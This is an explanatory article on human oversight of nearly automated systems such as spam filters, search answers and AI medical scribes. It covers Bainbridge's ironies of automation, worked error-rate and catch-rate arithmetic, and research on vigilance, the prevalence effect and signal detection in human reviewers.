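# Human oversight of nearly automated systems in email, search and medical records

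## Near-automated systems and the people who check them

Many computer systems now do nearly all of a task but still make mistakes often enough that a person has to check the results. This checking is usually called human oversight. Researchers first studied it in places like chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had given most of the work to automatic controls and kept a person on hand in case of trouble. The same arrangement now exists in email, web search and medical records, where the person checking usually has other work to do.

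Most errors in these systems are undramatic. A spam filter might put a dentist's reminder in the junk folder, so the patient misses the appointment. A search engine's written answer might give a museum's summer hours at the wrong time of year, so a visitor arrives to find it closed. The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes a real case from The Permanente Medical Group. A doctor mentioned scheduling a patient's prostate exam, and the group's AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) recorded the exam as already done. The same piece reports that most notes were accurate and only a tiny percentage contained errors of this kind.

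Doctors in Australia tell similar stories. Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, a selection of errors that doctors reported to a medical defence organisation, includes a scribe that made up a whole neurological examination. Another scribe gave a 12-year-old patient's age as 21, which a registrar spotted before finalising the note. The word "frequent" in AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* is the doctors' own, but anecdotes can't show how common hallucinations are, because nobody counted the notes that were fine. One of Avant's contributors pointed out that dictated reports also used to need careful checking.

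A near-automated system does most of a task unaided but errs often enough that a person has the job of checking it. This person, the reviewer, may be an employee or the user. A find-and-replace command is not near-automated because it does nothing unasked. Neither is a nightly backup that runs for years without anyone looking at it, because it is fully automated.

Whether a system is near-automated depends on the people who use it as much as on the software. The same spam filter is near-automated for someone who skims the junk folder every week and fully automated for someone who has never opened it. The error rate at which a system needs a reviewer also depends on the stakes. One mistake in twenty is acceptable without review when a music service picks songs, but not when a scribe writes medical notes.

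The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. A wrong output that gets through is a passed error. If a scribe gets 20 of every 1,000 notes wrong and the doctors who read them catch 15 of the 20, five wrong notes enter the files. The next doctor to open one of them has no particular reason to doubt it.

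Reported error rates depend on which errors a study counts. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, cites studies that report invented content at rates of around 1–3%, and warns that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and looser inconsistencies. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Song and colleagues found six omissions and one invention, a description of procedures that had not occurred, in 50 notes. It also describes a 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries, in which Grolleau and colleagues found inventions in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. In both studies, counting only inventions would miss most of the errors.

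Catch rates are harder still to pin down. An error that nobody noticed doesn't show up in anybody's tally.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long wanted a finer scale than "manual" and "automatic". The best-known one has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. A little higher, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level seven upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in how much the person hears about it afterwards.

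An AI scribe is at level five if a doctor must approve each note. A spam filter is around level eight, because it moves the message and the user finds out by looking. A search engine's written answer is lower than both, because it amounts to a recommendation that the reader can ignore.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. This describes the scribe better than a single number does, because the software handles nearly all of the listening and summarising while the doctor decides what goes into the record. Separating the stages also shows that problems are likely to arise because the doctor bases that decision on a summary the software prepared.

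Both schemes describe what a design allows a person to do, which can differ from what the person actually does. If a doctor approves every draft without reading it, a level-five system works almost like a level-ten one, even though its design is the same.

### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

People use "oversight" for at least four different jobs. The first is prior approval, where no output takes effect until a person agrees to it. The second is monitoring, where the system acts by itself while a person watches, ready to interrupt. The third is later correction, where the output takes effect at once and somebody repairs it if they notice something wrong. The fourth is auditing, where a person closely examines a sample of past outputs, mainly to learn how well the system is working.

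Oversight of medical records relies mostly on approving text before it enters the record. *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, from the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente, describes software that supplies a transcript and a draft summary. Physicians edit the draft before adding it to the patient's record. Their approval carries legal and professional weight because they take responsibility for the text by signing off on it. According to Doctors Manitoba's *AI scribe reminder*, the standards of the province's medical regulator make doctors responsible for the accuracy of their documentation, whether the first draft came from the doctor, an AI scribe or a human assistant.

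Kaiser Permanente also ran a 10-week pilot in early 2024, before the system went out to 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices, and closely analysed clinicians' feedback on its accuracy. Like the audit, this feedback can reveal errors, but only those the clinicians noticed. Someone else examining a random sample of finished notes could also find errors the clinicians had missed, but would have to work without the sound recording, because Kaiser Permanente doesn't keep it.

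Users can correct an email filter only after it has moved a message, and they may never look for that message. Search is similar. No one approves the answer before it appears, and the only correction may be that the reader, who asked because they didn't know, decides not to believe it. Pilots and plant operators traditionally watch a system as it runs and step in. This kind of oversight is less common in email, search and medical records, although software agents that send and delete mail on a user's behalf are introducing it to email.

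The jobs fail in different ways, so it is unhelpful to say only that a system "has human oversight". Prior approval can stop an error before it does any harm, but it requires attention to every output, including the great majority that are right. Correction afterwards takes less attention but lets some of the harm happen first. A person who watches and steps in has to be quick. An audit does not help a patient whose note was not sampled, but it is the best of the four for finding the error rate.

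### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise automatic systems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes the term to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and applies it to human factors engineering itself.

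She argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator. But designers make errors too, and those errors can become a major source of operating problems. (She conceded that the people who had collected data on this were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret.) Designers can also remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that perhaps nobody has thought much about.

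The operator's duties nearly always include monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around its target. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often. She also described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. A plant that needs a human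 takeover probably has something wrong with it, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

Monitoring may be worse, although it looks easier. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments on attention to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write a log doesn't solve it either, because people can copy down numbers without taking in what they are.

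A deeper objection would apply even if the operator never got bored. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the company asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look "acceptable". It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision that it wasn't good enough to make. Bainbridge called checking the computer in this way an impossible task.

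She also described a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual. Automation had left the operators a job that was "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the skills that the responsibility required. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of job, with very high responsibility and very little to do.

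Bainbridge accepted that automation can help. She cited work in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, although manual control had been better for a single simple task. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She added that simulators have limits because no one can simulate an unforeseen fault.

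### From the control room to the inbox

Later writers have found that Bainbridge's argument still holds. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains where technology is critical and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, applies her points to generative AI and adds automation bias, which is giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence supports. Most of its evidence on attention and on taking over from the machine comes from aircraft and cars, and it admits that we understand very little about how handing over parts of office work will affect people's skills. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues draw on studies of people using these systems and describe how the user's role shifts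 from producing work to evaluating it. They also say automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, which is very close to what Bainbridge wrote about plant operators.

The comparison with control rooms is imperfect. Much of the danger in a control room comes from time pressure, and Bainbridge thought that people working without it could be impressive problem solvers. A clinical note doesn't get worse while the doctor thinks about it, and taking over only means typing a corrected sentence. The doctor was also in the room and ought to remember whether the examination happened, at least if the draft comes up for approval the same day. A person reading a search engine's answer has no such memory to check it against and is much closer to the operator with the impossible task.

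The newer systems are in one respect harder to check than the old ones, because their errors are less obvious. When a system invents a neurological examination, the record has the same headings and confident phrasing as the record of a real one.

All three settings share the central tension in Bainbridge's paper. The better a system gets, the less often its reviewer needs to step in, and the less prepared the reviewer is to do so. Operators of a plant that almost never fails get none of the practice at thinking about the process that frequent alarms would give them, so Bainbridge suggested, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, halving a scribe's error rate halves the number of errors that doctors miss only if they keep catching the same share, and they now have half as many errors to keep them alert.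 A clinic that followed Bainbridge's advice about hands-on practice would have its doctors write some of their notes unaided each week, which would use up part of the time the scribe was meant to save.

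## What a human check adds when errors are rare

If e is the error rate and h is the reviewer's catch rate, then a share e(1 − h) of all outputs pass review with an error. In the earlier scribe example, e was 2% and h was 75%, so 0.5% of notes went into the files with an error.

Without a reviewer the figure would have been the full 2%. The check stops a share e·h of outputs from doing harm, and its value depends on how bad that harm would have been. Call this L, the loss from a passed error. The check also has costs. Reading takes time, which costs c for each output. Reviewers also make false corrections, changing or rejecting outputs that were right. Right outputs make up 1 − e of the total, the reviewer spoils a share f of them, and each spoiled output costs K. A check is worth making when

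e·h·L > c + f(1 − e)·K

L, K and c have to be in the same unit, such as money or minutes. The work of repairing an error once someone has found it should also be subtracted from L.

The last term is easy to forget, but reviewers do make things worse. A doctor might delete a symptom from a draft because she forgot the patient mentioned it. An email user might move a convincing phishing message from the junk folder to the inbox.

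### A thousand drafts

In this invented example, a doctor reads 1,000 drafts written by scribe software at one minute each, or nearly 17 hours in total. At first, 2% of the drafts are wrong and she catches 60% of those. The vendor then improves the software until only 0.2% are wrong, and the doctor, who now rarely finds an error, catches only 30% of the wrong drafts. In both cases, she wrongly changes 1% of the good drafts.

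| Per 1,000 drafts | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 0.6 |
| Passed errors | 8 | 1.4 |
| Good drafts spoiled | about 10 | about 10 |
| Reading time per error caught | 83 minutes | about 28 hours |

Passed errors fall from 8 to 1.4, so the arrangement is much safer, but almost all of the gain comes from the software. If the doctor stopped reading, the improved system would pass 2 errors per 1,000 drafts, so her 17 hours of work prevent 0.6 of an error. The vendor could prevent as many by lowering the error rate from 0.2% to 0.14%.

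If each spoiled draft takes ten minutes to put right later, checking the original system's drafts is worthwhile when a missed error does more harm than losing about an hour and a half of the doctor's time. With the improved system, the harm has to exceed that of losing about 31 hours. Many medical errors are that serious, but minor ones, such as a misspelt street name, are not.

When the system is rarely wrong, the doctor's review can spoil more drafts than it fixes. With the original system, she makes about 22 changes, 12 of which are needed, and her review reduces the number of wrong drafts from 20 to about 18. With the improved system, she makes between 10 and 11 changes, fewer than 6% of which are needed, and her review raises the number of wrong drafts from 2 to about 11. These totals count every mistake equally.

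Whether this matters depends on K. If the doctor has only replaced a good sentence with a clumsier one, K is close to zero and the spoiled drafts hardly count. If she has deleted a real allergy, K may be as large as L. In that case, no value of L would justify reading the improved system's drafts, because she would do more damage than she prevented even if her time were free.

Keeping f at 1% while h falls is a simplification. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who comes to require more evidence will catch fewer errors but also make fewer false corrections, so h and f are likely to fall together. Even if f halved along with h, in every 1,000 drafts the doctor would still spoil about five good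 ones and catch only 0.6 errors. To break even when K equals L, again ignoring her time, she would have to spoil no more than 6 good drafts in 10,000.

### When a better system lets more errors through

Improving the software can increase the number of errors that human reviewers miss. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%. For every 1,000 outputs, reviewers would then miss 6 of 15 errors, up from 4 of 20.

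Passed errors increase only if the share of errors that the reviewer misses, 1 − h, grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example the error rate fell by a quarter, so the miss rate had to rise by more than a third, from 20% to above about 27%, for more errors to pass. It doubled to 40%, so more errors passed.

Better systems aren't necessarily more dangerous, and a large enough improvement ensures that they aren't, because the errors that get past a reviewer can't outnumber the errors the system makes. At the start, 4 errors per 1,000 outputs were getting through, so any new system with an error rate below 0.4% would let fewer through even if nobody checked it. In the thousand-draft example, passed errors fell by more than 80% even though the catch rate halved.

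The more careful the reviewer, the smaller the lapse that cancels the benefit of a more accurate system. If a reviewer's catch rate slips from 95% to 90%, the share of errors she misses doubles, so halving the error rate leaves her missing as many errors as before. A reviewer who catches only 40% already misses 60%, so halving the error rate reduces the number he misses even if he stops reading.

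A lower catch rate doesn't always mean that the reviewer has become less attentive. Suppose that a system makes 20 errors, 10 obvious and 10 subtle, and that the reviewer catches 9 of the obvious ones and 3 of the subtle ones. Her catch rate is 60%, and she misses 8 errors. An update then removes only the obvious errors. She still catches 3 of the 10 subtle ones, but her catch rate is now 30%. The update has halved the system's errors, but the number she misses has fallen only from 8 to 7.

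### Rare per sentence, common per note

None of these rates means much without a unit, as a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues shows. In the study, reported in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), 50 doctors went through 12,999 sentences of notes written by language models and found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences. The study used earlier models and had ties to a vendor, so the figure may not describe a scribe on sale today.

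Even if only 1.47% of sentences contain something invented, a much larger share of the notes a doctor signs will, because each note has many sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent, the chance that no sentence contains an invention is 0.9853^30, or about 64%. The other 36% of notes would contain at least one invented statement. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign about seven such notes daily if she didn't check them.

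It is a strong assumption that invented sentences occur independently. A scribe that mishears one remark may write several false sentences about it, and an unclear recording may cause errors in half a note. With such clustering, the average could still be 0.44 invented sentences per note, but they would be concentrated in fewer notes. If they always came in threes, only about 15% of notes would contain any. The share of notes affected therefore has to be counted directly, because it can't be calculated from the sentence rate alone.

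Omissions have to be measured against the transcript, because missing information can't be counted in the note. Asgari and colleagues found that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained information missing from the note. At that rate, a consultation of 100 spoken sentences would have three or four omissions on average. This rate can't be added to the 1.47%, because a transcript and a note have different numbers of sentences.

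Even after researchers settle on a unit, they can count the same mistakes in several ways. Fox and colleagues' audit of scribes produced 618 verified findings but only about 265 distinct errors, because different searches had found the same errors more than once.

The catch rate also depends on whether it is measured by sentence or by note. Suppose the doctor notices 60% of invented sentences, again independently. She repairs some notes completely, but in others she fixes one invented sentence and misses another. The share of notes containing an invention falls from 36% to about 16% by the time she signs them, so her catch rate by note is about 55%. False corrections also add up across a note. If she wrongly changed 1% of the correct sentences, she would spoil at least one in about a quarter of the notes.

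An email filter that misfiles one message in 1,000 makes a mistake about every three weeks for someone who gets 50 messages a day. At a firm with 2,000 such employees, it misfiles 100 messages a day. Each employee could reasonably consider errors too rare to look for, while the firm's IT department could reasonably consider them routine.

### Accuracy, stakes and the price of supervision

In Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), Juan Mateos-Garcia treats supervision as an economic problem. An organisation earns a reward r when its algorithm makes a right decision and pays a penalty p when it makes a wrong one. The algorithm is right with probability a, and a human supervisor checks a share k of its decisions, at a cost of cs(k). Supervision makes economic sense when

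(r + p)(1 − a)k > cs(k)

This is close to the condition above. His 1 − a is the error rate, and his r + p corresponds to L, because correcting a mistake both avoids the penalty and gains the reward. In his model a supervisor who checks a wrong decision always spots the error and never spoils a right one, so k corresponds to the catch rate and f is zero. His condition is right, although the equation he derives it from has k in one place where it should have 1 − k.

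Mateos-Garcia acknowledges that people make mistakes too, and suggests treating these as a decline in productivity, which would make people less worth hiring. This works well for missed errors but not for false corrections. Low productivity means that a supervisor achieves little for her salary, but if she overturns enough good decisions, she leaves the organisation worse off even before her salary is counted.

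He concludes that supervision "makes more sense if the algorithm is not very accurate", since supervisors then spend less of their time on decisions that were already right. The formula supports this when only accuracy changes, but other factors usually change too, and very high stakes can justify supervising even an accurate algorithm.

Human checks can be more worthwhile on a system that rarely errs than on one that often does, if the rare errors are more harmful. Suppose a television recommender gets a fifth of its suggestions wrong, a system that drafts medical notes writes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 drafts, and checking a suggestion or a dose takes five seconds. A supervisor who recognised every bad suggestion would find one for every 25 seconds of work, but this would hardly be worth the wages, because viewers scroll past programmes they don't like. A doctor who noticed half of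 the dangerous doses would spend about 28 hours checking for each one she caught. Many hospitals would pay for those hours to prevent an overdose, even though the recommender errs 2,000 times as often.

Mateos-Garcia wouldn't disagree, because his condition includes the stakes and he contrasts television recommendations with a nuclear power station. Using accuracy alone to decide where to put reviewers is dangerous because engineers usually try hardest to avoid errors where errors are most harmful. A manager who withdrew reviewers from the most accurate systems could easily withdraw them from the ones where a single mistake matters most.

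However, high stakes don't justify a check if the reviewer catches almost no errors, and they often raise K along with L. In a medical record, wrongly removing a dose can be as dangerous as wrongly leaving one in. A check on a high-stakes system needs a low false correction rate as well as a good catch rate. The low false correction rate may be harder to achieve, because far more outputs are right than wrong.

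Supervision also becomes expensive as a system grows. An improvement to an algorithm applies to millions of decisions at once, while supervisors have to check decisions one by one. Mateos-Garcia therefore expected supervision to take up most of an organisation's wage bill as the number of decisions rose. His example was Facebook, which in 2017 was hiring 3,000 people to moderate content, almost a fifth of its workforce. YouTube had responded to a similar problem by stopping adverts on videos with fewer than 10,000 views, where a well-matched advert earned little and a badly matched one could be costly.

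He still thought that organisations should keep some human supervision even where errors do little harm, because accuracy can drop suddenly. The worked example doesn't account for this, because it holds the error rate fixed. If a faulty update raised the improved scribe's error rate from 0.2% to 5%, a doctor who catches only 30% of errors would go from finding one in about every 1,700 drafts to one in about every 67, and would soon notice the change. This is a good reason for someone to keep checking, but it doesn't require reading every draft.

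Some losses also take a long time to appear. Mateos-Garcia points out that the losses from YouTube's advertising errors became clear only when brands noticed their adverts next to hate videos. Until then, anyone estimating L from complaints would have greatly underestimated it.

### People who do worse than the machine they check

Experiments suggest that false corrections do real harm. In many of them, people work with a decision support system, which recommends an answer and leaves the decision to the person. "Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance" (Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, 2025) addresses the results. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on that paper, people do better with a highly accurate system than they would alone,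 but often do worse than the system would alone. The article uses the German word *verschlimmbessern* for this, meaning to make something worse by trying to improve it.

Gaube and colleagues cite the 2025 paper when they say that people miss wrong outputs and also introduce inaccuracies of their own. Only the second failing can explain why a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, because someone who missed every error and changed nothing would do as well as the machine alone.

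Luggage screening is a typical case. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) describes two laboratory experiments in which participants inspected X-rays of bags for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, while others had help from a system that was either highly reliable or much less so. Participants saw the system's advice before their own inspection in one experiment and after it in the other. The experiments tested whether time pressure would make people rely on the system more and so perform better. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and the person and the system together mostly did worse than the system alone.

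What people know about a system's reliability also affects how they perform with it. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome*, researchers told some participants that their system was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically, classified a median of 100% of cases correctly and took half as long to decide. In every other group, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone.

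Someone who always agrees with a 90% reliable system gets 90 cases in 100 right. To do better, she has to correct more of its 10 errors than she spoils of its 90 right answers. If she catches half of the errors, she has to wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of the 90 right answers. A 99% reliable system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, so if she still catches half, she has to wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of the 990 right answers.

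Blind agreement would avoid this problem but make the reviewer useless. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* illustrates the trade-off. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system improved more than those who didn't, but they also seemed more likely to endorse its mistakes. On average, neither group was as accurate as the system alone, though 46.3% of participants matched or beat it.

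An In-Mind article gives several reasons why people overrule a system that is better than they are. They underestimate its accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and they tend to trust human judgement more than a machine's. The article puts most weight on the need to contribute, because approving everything feels wrong to someone legally and ethically responsible for the result. Confidence probably matters too. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a theory that people rely on an alarm system when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and reports that most studies find that people rely on such systems too little.

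These results don't show that organisations should remove the person. A study that measures the share of correct decisions counts both kinds of mistake equally, but airport security staff would rather search ten harmless bags than let one bomb through. If L is much larger than K, a reviewer can lower overall accuracy and still be worth having.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance when the AI was the better of the two and to help when the person was. The participants mostly had only the same evidence as the machine. A doctor reading an AI scribe's draft also remembers the consultation, so her corrections are much less likely to be wrong.

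## Why attention falls when a system seldom fails

In the invented thousand-draft example, the doctor's catch rate halved when her scribe improved. Psychologists have found several reasons to expect such a drop. People get worse at watching for something the longer they do it. They miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and they pay less attention to a machine that has worked reliably. These are separate effects, found in different experiments, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

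### Two hours on watch

Norman Mackworth, whom Bainbridge cited, studied this at the request of the Royal Air Force. In the test he described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour, then fell more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports results from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

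Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. A telephone call or a half-hour break helped, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a memo asking staff to check carefully is a poor main safeguard. The article in Communications of the ACM also cites research linking jobs that consist mostly of monitoring to high stress and poor health.

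The three laboratories in these experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, which is rare only by laboratory standards. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and uses a scribe that gets 2% of notes wrong would see a wrong draft about once every two and a half days.

### Looking for what is seldom there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated airport baggage screening to study the effect of rarity. Observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. They could look for as long as they liked, so any misses were not caused by the tool disappearing from view.

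Twelve observers searched pictures for tools, which were present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. In the 1% condition, each observer searched 2,000 pictures containing about 20 tools. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool when tools were rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

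One kind of error can be rare even when there are many others to find. Wolfe and colleagues also reported that people missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones. A much larger dataset comes from Airport Scanner, a game whose players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

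This matters for systems that make several kinds of mistake. A doctor who corrects a misspelt drug name in every other note gets plenty of practice at finding that kind of mistake, but she may still miss the one note in 500 that records an examination she never did.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, American airport security officers and drivers watching for road hazards. The radiologists took part in a study of missed cancers in breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Screening in North America is likely to find only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so almost every image a radiologist examines is clear.

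### A machine that has worked so far

Neither of those experiments required automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when a person has to notice what an automatic monitor misses. Their 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed one, and the participants were then supposed to step in.

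For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. In a separate test, participants only had to monitor the system, without also steering or managing fuel. They noticed failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation was constant or variable.

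This experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, and some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor. People often cite the study to show that reliable machines make their users careless, but it is better evidence that people stop checking a machine once its behaviour seems settled. A system that seldom fails will seem settled quickly, and so might one that fails at the same modest rate every day.

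People who only monitored the system could recognise a failure, so those with other tasks probably missed failures because they were looking at something else. Whether they were complacent, meaning that they checked less closely than the error rate and stakes warranted, depends on what else they had to do. A pilot struggling to hold the aircraft level is right to ignore a dependable gauge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice can't overcome it.

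### How much evidence a reviewer wants

A falling catch rate can mean that a reviewer has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or that she now wants more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes between these causes.

Suppose that every output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs usually seem more wrong than right ones, but the two overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between how wrong the two kinds of output seem on average, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion is how wrong an output must seem before she objects.

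Sensitivity can be calculated from two observable rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate here is the catch rate, h, and the false-alarm rate is the false correction rate, f. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(84%) is 1, z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is −1 and z(2.3%) is −2.

A neutral reviewer with a d′ of 2 puts her criterion halfway between the two averages. She catches 84% of wrong outputs and objects to 16% of right ones. The z-scores of these rates are 1 and −1, so her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If she becomes more reluctant to object, she might catch 50% of wrong outputs and object to 2.3% of right ones. Her d′ is still 2, because 0 − (−2) = 2. She can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but she now lets through half of the errors instead of 16%.

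She should not simply go back to being neutral. The table shows how the same reviewer would do under four criteria if she checked 10,000 outputs and 100 of them were wrong.

| Criterion, with d′ = 2 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84 | 16 | about 1,570 |
| Reluctant | 50 | 50 | about 225 |
| As many misses as false alarms | 32 | 68 | 68 |
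| Fewest mistakes in total | 10 | 90 | 5 |

The neutral reviewer challenges nearly 19 correct outputs for every error she catches. If she tried to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and needless challenges equally, she would catch only 10 of the 100 errors. She would make 95 mistakes, compared with 100 if she approved everything without reading it.

In the notation of the previous section, she does best to object when an impression is at least (1 − e)K/(eL) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With an error rate of 1% and equal harm from either mistake, that ratio is 99, so she needs very strong evidence to object. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a false correction, the ratio is 1 and she should be neutral.

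People don't seem to work this out. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that observers instead try to make about as many misses as false alarms. When half the pictures contain a target, this gives them a neutral criterion. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer in the table would catch only about a third of the errors using this strategy, regardless of how much harm the missed errors might do.

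### What changes in the reviewer

When targets become rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. The comparison in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* shows this pattern in both radiologists and people with no training. This prevalence effect is mainly a shift in criterion, meaning that people need stronger evidence before they report a target, since a loss of sensitivity alone wouldn't make false alarms rarer.

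People seem to use one criterion to decide whether they have enough evidence to report a target and another to decide when to give up looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) separated the two in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives an everyday example. Someone asked to look out for lions in a local park won't search for long, and won't shout at a glimpse of light brown fur. On safari in the Serengeti, the same person might search all day and shout at once on seeing it.

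Making people search for longer solves only part of the problem, because they can look directly at a rare target and still fail to recognise it. *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion* (Collins and Schmidt, 2026) cites earlier work showing this.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if it moved the criterion without improving sensitivity. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that telling people they have missed more targets than they really have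 can also help. However, an employer who did this would be lying to the staff. Planted errors are a more honest way to give reviewers something to find.

The vigilance decrement has been harder to classify, and psychologists still disagree about it after more than 60 years. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a 1979 analysis by Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority.

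Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may not be real. In many vigilance experiments, people raise hardly any false alarms. If they then become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, and the formula for sensitivity can give a lower result even if sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016. Other researchers accused them of ignoring much of the evidence, and according to the review, it is also unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every case.

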